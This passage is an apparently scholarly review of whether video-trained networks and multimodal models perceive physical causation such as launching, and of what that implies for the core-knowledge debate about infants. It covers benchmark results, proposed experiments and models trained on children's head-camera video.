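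The results so far therefore bear more on core knowledge than on Michotte's theory. They suggest that a generic learner can acquire some expectations about how objects persist that nativists consider innate, but they don't yet show that it can learn to see one object launch another. Even a perfect score on the GRASP collisions would show only that the network predicts that a struck object will move. People also respond to a brief pause or a small gap before the second object moves, and they see the first object as making it move.

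## Whether video networks register launches, contact and causes

No published study seems to have shown launching, entraining or tool-effect displays to a network trained on video. This is odd, because the displays are easy to make and AI researchers know about them. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), a paper calling for AI with humanlike common sense, illustrates all three, along with triggering and the pauses and gaps that destroy the impression of launching. The closest test is the GRASP collision test, which Garrido and colleagues gave to V-JEPA, but it has no version with a pause at contact or a gap between the objects.

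### A fair test

A fair test could use the same four events as the baboon study: a launch, a launch with a pause at contact, a launch with a space between the objects, and a launch with both. Experimenters would show each event to a network with frozen weights and record its surprise score (the size of its prediction error) when the second object starts moving. Averaging over the whole video would mislead, because a pause adds still frames that are easy to predict.

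Two patterns of results would mean very different things. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Event | Two categories | Gaps add up |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Launch with a pause | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Launch with a space | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Launch with both | 3.6 | 4.9 |

In the first pattern, a pause or a space alone raises the score by about 1.5, and the two together raise it hardly any further. This separates the launch from the other three events, which is how people seem to sort them. In the second pattern, the pause adds 1.5 and the space adds 1.4, so the two together add 2.9. A network with this second pattern would be sensitive to both interruptions, as the baboons were, but would show no sign of a causal category.

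The first pattern could also arise simply because the score cannot go above 3.6. Experimenters could test this by adding an unrelated oddity to the event with both interruptions, such as B changing shape as it leaves. If the score then rose to 5, it could have reached 4.9 in the original event without hitting a ceiling.

The network might also have learned only that movement tends to continue smoothly, which could explain the newborns' preference for launches. The "slip" events from the adaptation experiments, in which A slides across B before B sets off, would help test this. Nothing interrupts the movement in a slip, but people don't usually see a launch. A network that groups events as people do should therefore give a slip about the same score as a launch with a pause.

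The interruptions need to be large, because the impression of launching faded only gradually in White's experiments. A half-second pause, which researchers have used with infants, and a gap several times the width of the objects would give a clearer contrast. Experimenters could then try shorter pauses and smaller gaps and check whether the network's scores change at about the same rate as the ratings in White's experiments. The shorter pauses would require a higher frame rate than V-JEPA had in its physics tests, where a 100 ms pause could fall entirely between two frames.

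Surprise scores respond to many things besides physics, so a second measure would be useful. Experimenters could repeat the baboons' sorting task with linear probes, training one to separate the launch from the other three events and another to separate the event with both interruptions from the rest. As with the baboons, the first grouping should be clearly easier to learn only if the network represents something like causality.

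### Roles, new shapes and other causal events

Even a network that passed these tests might have learned only that things start moving when something touches them. People also see which object makes the other move. Six-month-olds seem to as well, judging by their reaction to reversed launches.

Experimenters can't habituate a network with frozen weights as they would an infant, because repetition doesn't weaken its responses. They could instead compare how much its codes change when they reverse a launch and when they reverse a launch with a pause. Only reversing the launch without a pause swaps causal roles. If the codes changed by 5.0 for that launch and 3.0 for the event with a pause (invented numbers), the extra 2.0 might reflect the roles.

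It might also reflect the single unbroken movement in a launch, the same objection that critics can raise to the infant experiment. A better test would train a probe to identify which object acts on the other in ordinary launches, then try it on White's display, in which B, the second object to move, seems to push A away. A probe that had learned only to pick the first mover would wrongly pick A.

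Researchers should also test the probes on shapes, colours and directions that were absent from training. People see a launch whether the objects are two squares, two discs, or a ball and a spot of light. If a probe trained on discs failed on squares, the network would probably not represent launches as a single kind of event.

Entraining needs its own test, because adults' visual systems process it differently from launching and infants draw different inferences about the two. A network could easily learn one and not the other, since clean collisions may be rare in ordinary video. White found that a wide space between the objects weakens entraining less than launching, so a network that responded to the space equally in both events would differ from people, even if it could tell the events apart.

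Experimenters can test for the tool effect by deleting the intermediate object, C, and leaving everything else the same, which turns the video into a launch with a space. A and B move identically in both videos, so a network that gives a higher score only when C is missing must be using C to connect them. Experimenters would also need a version in which C is present but not touching B, in case the network merely predicts a filled space more easily than an empty one.

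### What a pass would prove

If a network with no built-in launch detector passed all these tests after training only on video, Michotte's claim that the mechanism must be innate would lose much of its support, though infants might not learn the same way.

Training on internet video would complicate this conclusion. Cartoons, video games and physics demonstrations contain many simple shapes that hit and push each other, and their makers designed these movements to look right to people. An animator who draws a ball knocking over a skittle relies on human causal perception to time the movement. A network could therefore pick up human preferences from animation rather than develop them from footage of real events. Researchers could rule this out by training a copy of the network on unedited footage alone.

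Failure would be hard to interpret without simpler checks. If a network cannot represent two separate objects, or doesn't receive enough frames to show when the second one starts moving, its scores are weak evidence of whether it registers causes. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Does Physics Knowledge Emerge in Frontier Models?*, included such checks when testing six multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures and video. They asked the models to predict simulated collisions, and tested separately whether the models could identify objects and colours and whether they could reason about motion.

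### A launching task in still pictures

Most of the evidence comes from multimodal language models and video generators. Both learn from text as well as images, which complicates the comparison with infants. They may succeed by relying on written descriptions of collisions, or fail because they connect words to pictures poorly.

One experiment did use a task derived from Michotte's displays. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) gave five models still pictures of two balls, A and B, with arrows showing their paths. The models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that ball B went through a gate, or missed it. They also rated whether B would have gone through if A had not been there.

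The researchers measured how closely each model's ratings followed people's, using a regression coefficient on which zero means no relationship. An individual person's ratings followed the group's with a coefficient of 0.85 on both questions. The best model, Fuyu, which is small and open, scored 0.26 on what happened and 0.42 on what would have happened. Claude 3's ratings of what happened had a slight negative relationship with people's (−0.22), and GPT-4V answered 100 every time when asked what would have happened.

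These results provide little evidence about causal perception, partly because some models could hardly interpret the pictures. Most had trouble identifying which way the balls were moving, although the instructions explained the arrows and the balls always moved from right to left. Fuyu, the best performer, labelled the white background pink every time. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and later models interpret pictures far better.

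Doing well on this task would not show that a model has a causal impression. People see a launch because of the timing of two movements, and a still picture doesn't show timing. The question about what would have happened without A also calls for reasoning, and someone could answer it correctly by extending B's arrow with a ruler.

### Finding the moment of contact

A network that can't tell when two things touch can't distinguish a launch from a similar event in which the first object stops short of the second. In *Action Without Interaction*, Harari, Sidorov and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks can detect contact in films of people handling everyday objects. Harari had earlier helped design the program that learned to recognise hands from mover events.

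The researchers cut 99 clips of ten frames each from 33 videos. Each clip contained one moment when a hand or object touched something or let go of it. Five multimodal models had to identify the frame where this happened. For comparison, two people who knew nothing about the study did the same task.

| | Exact frame | Within one frame |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About chance | 43% |
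| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 35% |
| Random guessing | 10% | About 28% |

The last figure assumes that the event is equally likely to fall in any of the ten frames. On that assumption, GPT-5.2 was only slightly better than guessing, even with the more generous scoring. Showing models worked examples helped a little. With two examples, GPT-5.2 found the exact frame 18% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 21%. Asking models to explain their reasoning did not consistently improve their results.

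The same models identified objects and actions well. Gemini 3 Pro named the objects correctly in 97% of videos, and its first five choices included the correct action in 88%. But the frames the models picked as the moment of contact often showed a clear gap between the hand and the object. They could evidently recognise that someone was picking up a cup without locating the moment when the hand touched it.

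In another set of clips, hands and objects moved but never made or broke contact. Four of the five models still named a frame every time, and the fifth, Qwen2.5-VL, correctly reported no event in 18% of trials. The two people were right in 70%. The standard instructions stated that the frames showed an interaction, which may have encouraged the models to report one, although the people did much better.

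Some part of these systems may still register contact. A model has to turn what its vision network detects into words, and information may be lost in the process, especially when the answer is a frame number. Harari and colleagues suspect that the visual and linguistic parts are poorly connected. However, they also cite a 2024 study in which self-supervised vision networks struggled to identify contact even after extra training for the task, so language may not be the only problem.

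Grasping and releasing are closer to entraining than to launching, because the hand and the object move together. The experiment also didn't test whether the models could identify what made anything move. The newest models it tested came out at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Google have released stronger ones since, but there seem to be no results for them on this task yet.

### Telling forwards from backwards

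A network that knows what usually causes what should often be able to tell when a film is running backwards, because the pieces of a broken cup do not jump together and rise to the table. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) tested multimodal models on 212 three-second clips of everyday events, each played in both directions. The clips showed people or vehicles moving forwards, things falling or scattering, and hands dividing material or adding to it.

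People told reversed clips from ordinary ones with 89.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.1%. With their usual settings, GPT-4.1 scored 60.1% and GPT-5 scored 56.1%. The human score is inflated because the researchers had removed clips that people found ambiguous. On the original, larger set, people were right 77.6% of the time and mistook 39% of the reversed clips for ordinary ones.

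Most of the models showed the same bias much more strongly. GPT-4o labelled 87% of the clips as forwards. Longer reasoning tended to make the bias worse. In one reversed clip of arm-wrestling, a man's arm rises from the table to the upright starting position. Qwen2.5-VL correctly described how a match normally goes, but then reported nothing unusual in the clip. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected that the arm was moving the wrong way.

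More frames hardly helped GPT-4.1, which scored 57.3% with two frames per second and 60.6% with all thirty. Two smaller models still scored about 50% after extra training on up to 5,000 labelled examples. But the researchers kept the vision part of each model fixed during this training. If that part did not clearly represent the order of events, training the rest of the model could not have supplied the missing information.

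Even a perfect score at telling reversed films from forward ones would be weak evidence of causal perception. A viewer who knows that smoke normally spreads can tell that a film of smoke flowing back into a chimney is reversed, without seeing anything as a cause. To isolate the role of causal perception, experimenters need to compare scores on reversed films that contain visible causes with scores on those that don't.

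### Causes and the direction of time

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *YoCausal* with 13 open video generators released between 2023 and 2025. These are diffusion models, so the researchers added the same noise to the forward and backward versions of each video and measured how well the generator removed it. They counted larger errors on the backward version as a correct response.

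They used 1,232 real videos of daily life, physics demonstrations, human actions and animals. Gemini 3 Pro, a multimodal model, sorted these into videos that contained a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, and videos that didn't, such as a car cruising along a road. The measure of causal understanding was

(correct responses to causal videos) − (correct responses to non-causal videos)

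with both figures as percentages. The idea comes from Leslie and Keeble's infant experiment. If reversing a causal video is odd for two reasons, the direction of time and the swapped cause and effect, a generator that registers both should do better on causal videos.

| | All videos | Causal | Non-causal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.1% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |
| Wan2.1 (large) | 53.2% | 54.8% | 48.9% | 5.9 |
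| Wan2.2 (large) | 54.2% | 55.7% | 50.2% | 5.5 |
| Wan2.1 (small) | 45.5% | 46.9% | 41.6% | 5.4 |
| LTX-Video (small) | 58.9% | 58.0% | 58.2% | −0.2 |
| LTX-Video (large) | 56.5% | 54.7% | 59.0% | −4.3 |

The two LTX-Video models detected reversal best, but they did no better on causal videos than on others. At least on this measure, a model can therefore be sensitive to the direction of time without being especially sensitive to causes. The Wan models showed the opposite pattern, and their differences look close to the human difference.

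That closeness is misleading because people recognise most reversed videos of either kind, which leaves little room for a difference, while the large Wan2.1 is near chance on both. The small Wan2.1 also gets a difference of 5.4, despite doing worse than chance on both kinds. Xie and colleagues warn that the difference means little when overall performance is this poor, and they rank the generators on both measures together.

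Something other than time or causality also seems to affect the errors. HunyuanVideo responded correctly to 86.5% of the videos of human actions but only 25.8% of those of daily life, where the backward versions were usually easier for it. A generator that merely couldn't distinguish forward from backward should have scored about 50% on both, and chance can't explain a score as low as 25.8%. The way each collection was filmed or processed may play a part.

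The researchers checked several other explanations. The causal and non-causal videos contained similar amounts of movement, and removing the text descriptions from the generators' input did not change the sign of the difference in any of the three models they tested. Their overall ranking of the generators also agreed fairly well with the preferences of 40 people, who compared generated videos and chose those with more plausible causes and effects. But larger models tended to do better on the benchmark, and people may have preferred their videos for reasons unrelated to causality.

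In their infant experiment, Leslie and Keeble used the same objects and movements in both films and changed only the pause. The videos compared here, such as a hammer breaking a vase and a car on a road, differ in almost everything. Many causal events involve breaking, spilling or scattering, which are harder to undo than steady motion. A generator might therefore respond more strongly to reversed causal videos because broken vases don't reassemble, without representing the hammer as what broke the vase.

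The method also can't be used on launches, because a launch played backwards is a physically normal launch in the other direction. The infants in Leslie and Keeble's experiment presumably looked longer because the roles had changed, not because the reversed film looked impossible. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with Newton's cradle, a toy in which a row of hanging steel balls passes a knock from one end to the other.

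### Changing one thing

Another way to test for causal knowledge is to change a cause and see whether the effect changes with it. In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave each of nine video generators a real photograph and two descriptions that differed in one physical detail. In one pair, a car pulls away either at a crawl or as fast as it can. Neither description includes how far the car gets, so the generator has to infer it.

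The test contains 319 such pairs, from driving and from robot arms handling objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each video separately, then judged whether the two videos in a pair differed as they should. It agreed with human judges on 82% of decisions, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (84%).

The best generator, Grok Imagine, passed 69.0% of the checks on separate videos and 51.7% of those on pairs. Veo 3.1 scored 68.9% and 50.9%. The drop was much larger in some open models. With HunyuanVideo 1.5, 64.4% of separate videos followed basic physics, but only 12.2% of pairs diverged in a physically sensible way.

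Cai and colleagues' figures suggest that this gap comes mainly from videos that are faulty by themselves. In the 314 cases where both videos passed every separate check, the outcomes failed to differ correctly only 8.3% of the time, so most failures must have involved at least one faulty video. They interpret the gap as evidence that a generator can make convincing videos while ignoring the cause that should distinguish them, which does happen, but apparently in a minority of the failures.

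The generators handled some kinds of cause much better than others. On average across the generators, the outcome changed correctly in 40.4% of pairs that varied the force or extent of an action, 14.2% of pairs that varied how slippery a surface was, and 7.4% of pairs that varied an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that generators respond best to changes with obvious visible effects. Many videos show a harder push producing faster movement, but a heavy box can look exactly like a light one.

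Even the best generators had difficulty with timing. When the descriptions changed the order of two actions, such as whether a gripper closed before or after it reached an object, the outcomes were correct in 15.3% of pairs. This is relevant to launching, which depends on one movement beginning just as another ends. However, all these changes were made in the text descriptions, so a generator might have failed because it misread "before" and "after".

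Multimodal models have similar trouble when they only have to answer questions. Foss, Evans and colleagues found in *CausalVQA* that leading models did much worse than people on questions about real videos, especially when they had to anticipate what would happen next or consider a hypothetical change.

### Chains of collisions

The test closest to a series of launches is a chain of causes, such as a row of dominoes. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a physics simulator to build 50 scenes in which one event sets off another. They gave nine open video generators the first frame and a description of each scene, then compared the generated videos with the simulations.

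They measured the overlap between the areas where things moved in the two videos. An overlap of 1 means the areas match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap at all. The average was 0.194 when movement only had to occur in the right place, and 0.043 when it also had to occur at the right time. The best generator on both measures, the large Wan2.2, scored 0.312 and 0.080.

The strict timing measure is harsh because a single frame doesn't show exactly how fast a ball will roll, and a small early error throws off everything that follows. The researchers therefore stretched and shifted the generated videos in time to find the best match. This raised the average only from 0.043 to 0.063, so speed alone doesn't explain most of the mismatch. In one domino scene, Wan2.2 replayed an earlier part of the movement instead of continuing the chain.

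The researchers also gave the generators a full description of the chain of events. An automated evaluator's average score for whether the right events occurred in the right relations rose from 0.193 to 0.325, but the overlap in place and time rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. The generators had trouble showing the events even when they did not have to predict them.

The researchers examined 90 generated videos in detail to find where each chain first went wrong. In 84.4% of them, the first failure was that the scene became inconsistent or an expected event didn't happen. In the rest, the chain broke down later, because the events had the wrong causes, order or outcome. The results may therefore understate how well these generators represent causes, because when one domino melts into the next, the video can't show whether the first would have knocked the second over.

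Cosmos3-Nano, a 2026 model, shows signs of progress. It had the highest score for events when models were not told what would happen (0.357, compared with 0.252 for Wan2.2), although its timing was no better than average. The study tested no closed models, which did considerably better than open ones in *What-If World*.

Li and colleagues also changed the scenes by deleting, moving or resizing an object, or by changing its mass. Removing a domino from the middle of a row resembles removing C from the tool effect. The dominoes before the gap should still fall, and those beyond it should stay standing if the gap is too wide for a falling domino to reach across. Across 225 pairs of scenes, the generators rarely made the right changes and often altered movements that should have stayed the same.

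But a generator that can't produce the original domino chain correctly will also score badly on the altered one, whatever it has learned about causes. A fairer comparison would use only rows whose fall the generator had already rendered correctly, then remove one domino and check whether the fall stopped there.

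## Whether a child's experience is enough

### The core-knowledge argument

No infant could watch the million hours of video that Meta used to train V-JEPA 2. The case for core knowledge depends on what infants could learn from the experience they do have:

1. Infants have certain knowledge about objects at an early age.
2. By that age, their experience has been too limited, or of the wrong kind, to teach them this.
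3. Therefore, the knowledge is innate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of reasoning a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The second premise is easy to defend for newborns, who have seen almost nothing, but it gets harder to defend with each month of age.

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, the best-known defender of core knowledge, was once quite cautious about it. In *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge* (1998), she placed theories on a spectrum from knowledge being wholly learned to wholly unlearned, and considered the extremes least plausible. She argued that three-month-olds can't have learned the basic properties of objects by handling them, because they don't yet reach for things. They must have either learned by looking or developed the knowledge without experience of objects, and she wrote that experiments had not yet shown which. In *Précis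 of What Babies Know* (2024), she goes further and describes six core systems, including one for objects and one for agents, that work from birth and that humans share with many other animals.

When a rod moves back and forth behind a block that hides its middle, four-month-olds treat it as one connected rod. Newborns in a 1990 study seemed to see two separate pieces, which suggested that infants have to learn to see the whole. But in later studies, two-month-olds treated the rod as connected when experimenters made its movement easier to detect, and newborns did so when it moved in rapid jumps. The earlier failures may have come from an immature sense of motion rather than ignorance about objects.

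None of this concerns one object making another move. The core principle closest to launching is contact, which Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core Knowledge*, define as the rule that objects do not interact at a distance. The research they cite includes Leslie and Keeble's experiment with six-month-olds. Newborns also look longer at launches, but that may be only because they like smooth movement. So for contact, the argument still depends on the second premise.

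"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" defends a looser version of Spelke's argument. It compares a young child's grasp of objects and agents to start-up software that helps the child learn new tasks from a few examples, but it leaves open whether that grasp is learned. A network that acquired the same grasp from video would therefore count against Spelke's argument but not against this version.

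Berke and Jara-Ettinger note that core knowledge is usually said to exist because it would be hard to learn and because it makes other learning easier. Empiricists mainly dispute the first reason. They can accept that infants know about contact by six months and still argue that six months is long enough to learn it.

### Networks trained on children's video

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) assume that young children are awake for about ten hours a day. At that rate, a six-month-old would have had about 1,800 hours of visual experience, though the real figure is probably lower because young babies sleep more. Garrido and colleagues' V-JEPA needed only 128 hours of online tutorials, but went through them about 2,000 times. People also film tutorials so that viewers can follow what is happening, whereas a child's view is often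 shaky, blurred and limited to the same few rooms.

Researchers can test the premise about quantity more directly with video from cameras that children wear on their heads. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (Orhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, used 194 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 31 months. The network learned by filling in the missing pixels of clips with 90% of the picture hidden. The researchers then gave it up to 50 labelled examples of each of 174 actions, such as pouring something into a cup until it overflows. It recognised them about as well as a network trained on 200 hours of varied YouTube clips.

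On ten simple actions that most 30-month-olds should understand, the network's first five guesses included the right answer 36% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. Before training with labels, its internal representations hardly grouped these actions. Orhan and colleagues did not test what the network had learned about physics, and a network can learn to recognise an action without representing what made the object move.

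Aw, Lee and colleagues (2025) included a test of one object acting on another in *Learning visual cognition from children's visual experiences*. They trained networks on about 800 hours of BabyView, a collection of head-camera video from many children, and tested how well the networks predicted what would happen when something in a picture moved. The test had ten examples in each of five categories, one of which combined solidity with the transfer of force between objects. All the networks predicted that a single object would move as a whole. Among those trained on children's video, only the ones given information about motion did well in the other categories.

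That result is weak evidence about what networks can learn from children's video. The motion information came from a separate network that the researchers had not trained on BabyView, so the successful networks had indirect help from other video.

### A network that learns from one child's view

The 2026 work removed this weakness. Its network, called a Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), starts with random weights and learns only from pairs of frames, 150 to 450 ms apart. The network receives the whole first frame and random patches covering a tenth of the second frame, and must fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches mainly help the network work out what has moved. "Zero-shot" means the network then does other tasks without having seen examples of them.

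BabyZWM, the version for children's video, trained on 868 hours of BabyView from 34 children. Aw and colleagues tested its physics with 100 pairs of photographs of a hand moving one or two objects on a table. The network received the first photograph, a patch showing where the hand ended up, and patches of the border to show that the camera had not moved. It then predicted the second photograph. The pairs fell equally into five categories:

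- An object moves as a whole when the hand moves part of it.
- An object falls when the hand removes what supports it.
- An object moves along with the one beneath it.
- An object moves when the hand pushes another object into it.
- An object stays still when the hand moves a different object elsewhere.

A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than to the starting photograph.

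| Network | Training video | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ZWM | About 7,000 hours from the internet and research collections | 100% |
| BabyZWM | 868 hours from children's head cameras | 95% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than a million hours | 96% |
| Baby V-JEPA 2 | 868 hours from children's head cameras | 37% |

ZWM predicts pixels and V-JEPA 2 predicts codes, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the effect of children's video is clear within each kind of network. Training on it hardly lowered ZWM's score, while Baby V-JEPA 2's predictions usually stayed closer to the starting picture than to the outcome.

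Another version of BabyZWM did about as well on most tasks after training on only 132 hours of recordings from a single child. It still did so when it went through the recordings once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within periods of up to a day. This is much closer to a child's situation than training on thousands of repetitions.

The category in which one object pushes another is the most relevant to causal perception. A finer measure than the test in the table counted a prediction as accurate if its error was less than half the size of the real movement. By this measure, BabyZWM was accurate in 93% of these examples for the object the hand pushed, and in 86% for the objects together. Neither figure gives the accuracy for the struck object alone. The test in the table is even easier to pass, because a prediction that moved the first object correctly and left the second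 where it was could still be closer to the outcome than to the start.

These events also resemble entraining more than launching, since the hand keeps pushing. Two photographs can't show a pause at contact, so the test can't show whether the network is sensitive to timing in the way people are.

Aw and colleagues also ran a small test that came closer to a launch. It used 12 scenes without a hand, each containing a heavier object, such as a brick or a bag of rice, and a lighter one, such as a foam cube or a paper cup. They moved one object into the other by shifting a patch of it. BabyZWM predicted that the heavier object, when moved, would displace the lighter one, whereas the lighter object would stop against the heavier one without moving it.

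This suggests that a network can learn from children's video that one object can move another without a hand. But the test produced no score, and its designers call it preliminary. The network may have learned only that bricks and bags of rice rarely move in people's homes. A scene with two unfamiliar objects of the same size, one of which had earlier proved hard to push, would distinguish these possibilities, although the network would need a longer memory to use that information.

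### How far the result weakens the second premise

If BabyZWM's predictions reflect knowledge of contact, a few hundred hours of video from a child's viewpoint can be enough to learn something about it. That is evidence against the claim that children have too little visual experience by six months, but it isn't conclusive, because most of the video shows what children see after that age.

BabyView begins at about five months and includes about 100 hours of video from a preschool for three- to five-year-olds. The single child's video covers ages 9 to 30 months. Children of that age walk around, pick things up and knock them over, while a three-month-old mostly lies or sits where someone has put it. A newborn's vision is also much less sharp than a camera's. A stricter experiment would train a network only on video from the first six months, blurred to match infants' eyesight at each age.

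Baby V-JEPA 2's failure shows that the same video can be enough for one learner and not for another. Most of what the designers built into ZWM concerns how it learns. When they instead hid 90% of both frames during training, the network's accuracy at judging which of two points was farther away fell from 94% to 72%. Requiring the network to work out movement from a few patches evidently helped it learn.

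The designers also wrote the procedures that extract answers from the network. To find an object's outline, for example, a program shifts one patch of the object and checks what else the network moves with it. This builds in the idea that the parts of an object move together, but the network has to learn which parts those are. Aw and colleagues describe the whole design as a form of "architectural nativism", in which the learning machinery and these procedures are innate but the knowledge is not. They suggest that evolution might have supplied similar procedures as fixed circuits in the brain.

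That position fits neither side's view well. An extreme empiricist would not want a separate innate procedure for each task. Spelke and Kinzler attribute to the core system the knowledge that objects must touch to affect each other, but neither the training nor the physics procedure contains such a rule.

### Whether watching is the wrong kind of experience

A nativist can give up the claim about the quantity of experience and argue instead that watching can't teach anyone about causes, however long it lasts. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* sets out this objection. A child playing with a toy can do something and see what changes. But a network trained on video can't intervene in what it sees, so it has to distinguish causes from correlations without the most useful evidence.

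Suppose a light often goes on just before a fan starts. The light might power the fan, or someone might have pressed a switch that controls both. A child could cover the light or unplug it and see whether the fan still turned. A network that only watches would predict when the fan starts equally well under either explanation.

The usual reply is that a network must learn how the world works to predict well, because it is hard to predict the next frame without knowing how objects move. Language models similarly learn a good deal of grammar by predicting the next word. This is a good reason to expect a network to learn regularities, but it doesn't solve the problem of the light and the fan.

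A better reply is that video contains other people's interventions. When a hand reaches into a still scene and pushes a cup, the cup's movement has an obvious cause. BabyZWM seems to use this, since some of its internal components give particular weight to the patches showing the hand when it predicts how an object will move. Aw and colleagues caution that this is only indirect evidence of how the network reaches its prediction.

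Watching interventions is still less informative than making them. People often act in response to something else in the scene. If parents usually grab a cup just as it starts to tip, a network might learn that reaching hands make cups tip. A child who pushes the cup for no particular reason gets cleaner evidence of what pushing does.

Head-camera video shows the child's own actions but not what the child intended or felt. A network can still be given some information about the child's movements. Aw and colleagues (2025) also trained a network on readings from a motion sensor in the camera, and it learned to predict how a scene would look after a turn of the head. A similar network trained with sensors on the child's hands could learn what the child's pushes do, which would make it a better test of White's action theory than a network trained only on video.

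ZWM's designers intervene after training instead, by shifting a patch and having the network predict what follows. But the network learned to treat such patches as clues about what has happened. If they shifted the patch containing a ball's shadow, the network would probably predict that the ball moves too, because balls and their shadows move together in video. That would be a sensible inference from the shadow's movement, but it wouldn't mean that the network represents the shadow as causing the ball to move. The procedure has the same ambiguity when one object strikes another.

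The logic of the objection is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* tested eight video generators on 66 filmed situations, including a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The best scored 29.5, where 100 is how closely two real recordings of the same event match. The generators dated from 2023 and 2024, and their low scores can't show whether they needed interaction or just better training. According to the paper, either might help.

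The objection that networks don't act matters less for launching, because the pattern of contact and timing that people respond to is visible in video. If watching isn't enough to learn this, young infants have the same problem, since three-month-olds can kick and suck but can't yet push one object into another. The objection, which empiricists sometimes raise against networks, would then support the nativist view of infants.

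### Whether networks learn in a child's order

If infants learn about objects in roughly the way networks do, they might also learn things in a similar order. Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023) compared the two in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*. They trained networks to predict computer-generated videos of blocks resting on each other, objects passing behind screens, and objects rolling down a slope into others, then measured the networks' surprise at possible and impossible endings.

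The clearest comparison concerns support. According to Baillargeon's research, infants go through four stages:

| Age | What infants think keeps a block up |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Any contact with another block |
| About 5 months | Resting on top of the other block |
| 6.5 months | Resting on it with enough overlap |
| 12.5 months | Enough overlap, allowing for the block's shape |

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested two ideas about what produces such stages. One is that a learner gradually improves with training, so they tested a network repeatedly as it learned. The other is that a child's mental model becomes more complex, so they compared fully trained networks that could store different amounts of information about a scene.

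Neither idea reproduced the stages infants go through. The network learned three of the four rules about support, but all at about the same time. It did better on the rule about shape, which infants learn last, than on two of the others. With collisions, it never made infants' early mistake of expecting every struck object to move equally far. It also didn't go through the stage, at about eight months, when infants expect a tall object not to move when hit.

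The researchers suspect that infants learn this last expectation by moving among walls and furniture, which rarely budge. They had trained their network only on simple artificial scenes and proposed using head-camera video instead. In an earlier study by Binz and Endres, a network had learned about support and hidden objects in the same order as children, but that study used simpler pictures and limited the network in a different way. So even in 2023, the mismatch might have come from the experiment's design.

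Researchers have since measured how quickly BabyZWM learns from children's video. It made 80% of its eventual improvement at judging depth after 5% of its training, on the physics test after 9%, at tracking motion after 17%, and at finding the outlines of objects after at least 70%. The full training corresponds to about 95 days of waking experience, so the model reached the 80% mark after about eight days on the physics test and after more than two months on outlines.

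This order seems to conflict with core-knowledge theory, in which infants need to represent objects before they can apply physical principles to them. But Aw and colleagues warn that the tests differ in difficulty and in how quickly a network can reach the maximum score. Predicting roughly where a pushed cup will go may be easier than tracing its outline exactly. The researchers have not yet given infants and the network matching tests, and their physics categories don't separate the stages that Baillargeon found.

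The expectation about tall objects would be a good place to start. BabyZWM already seems to predict that heavy-looking things stay put when something hits them. If it also predicted this for tall, light boxes for part of its training, and a network trained on artificial scenes did not, children's surroundings would be a likely source of the mistake. Even if the model and infants went through the same stages in the same order, that would not prove that infants learn the same way, because maturation of the eyes, brain and muscles can also produce stages.

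### Learning about objects from ten frames

Infants might need much less experience if they learned by looking for the simplest explanation of what they see. Fränken, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, showed how this could work. Their system watches ten frames of a simple animation and searches for a short program that reproduces them. It prefers programs according to Bayes' rule:

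P(program | frames) ∝ P(program) × P(frames | program)

The first term on the right favours simple programs, and the second favours programs that fit the frames.

Suppose a block slides behind a screen and comes out on the other side. A single rule, "move one step to the right in each frame", fits every frame in which the block is visible, provided the block still exists while hidden. Treating it as one block that vanished and another that appeared takes more rules, so the system comes to represent the hidden block. When the block never reappears, the evidence is weaker and the system finds the rule less readily.

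It also worked out how many objects a scene contained. It counted two touching blocks as one object if they moved together, because one rule was enough, and as two if only one of them moved, because it then needed two rules. It could also describe a melting block, so it did not require objects to keep their shape.

Fränken and colleagues conclude that infants may not need a system specifically for objects. But their model starts with an instruction that shifts a whole shape by a chosen number of steps. A program using this instruction automatically keeps the shape rigid and moves it steadily, while making the shape melt takes a more complicated program. Much of what the model seems to learn about objects is therefore easy to express from the start. A separate network had also learned in advance how to turn the images into codes.

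None of the system's eight test scenes involved one object making another move. Its basic instructions don't include "if these touch, then move that", so a launch would be hard for it to express. Adding this instruction would make launches easy to learn from a few examples, but it would also build in much of what the experiment was meant to explain.

Later networks have learned from ordinary video that objects persist, without any such instructions, as V-JEPA's scores on IntPhys show. They needed hundreds of hours of video instead of ten frames. An infant with a few hundred hours of experience could therefore learn this with much less built-in structure than this system has.

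### What can be learned may still be innate

If a vision system trained on a child's video succeeded completely, the core-knowledge argument would lose a premise, but its conclusion could still be true. Nativists would then need direct evidence, such as an ability found in newborns or in animals raised without the relevant experience.

Depth perception can be easy to learn from visual experience even though some animals have it without any. BabyZWM learned to judge depth from children's video in the equivalent of less than a week. But in experiments that Spelke describes, rats raised in the dark avoided an apparent drop the first time they saw one, and newborn goats placed on a small raised platform would not start walking.

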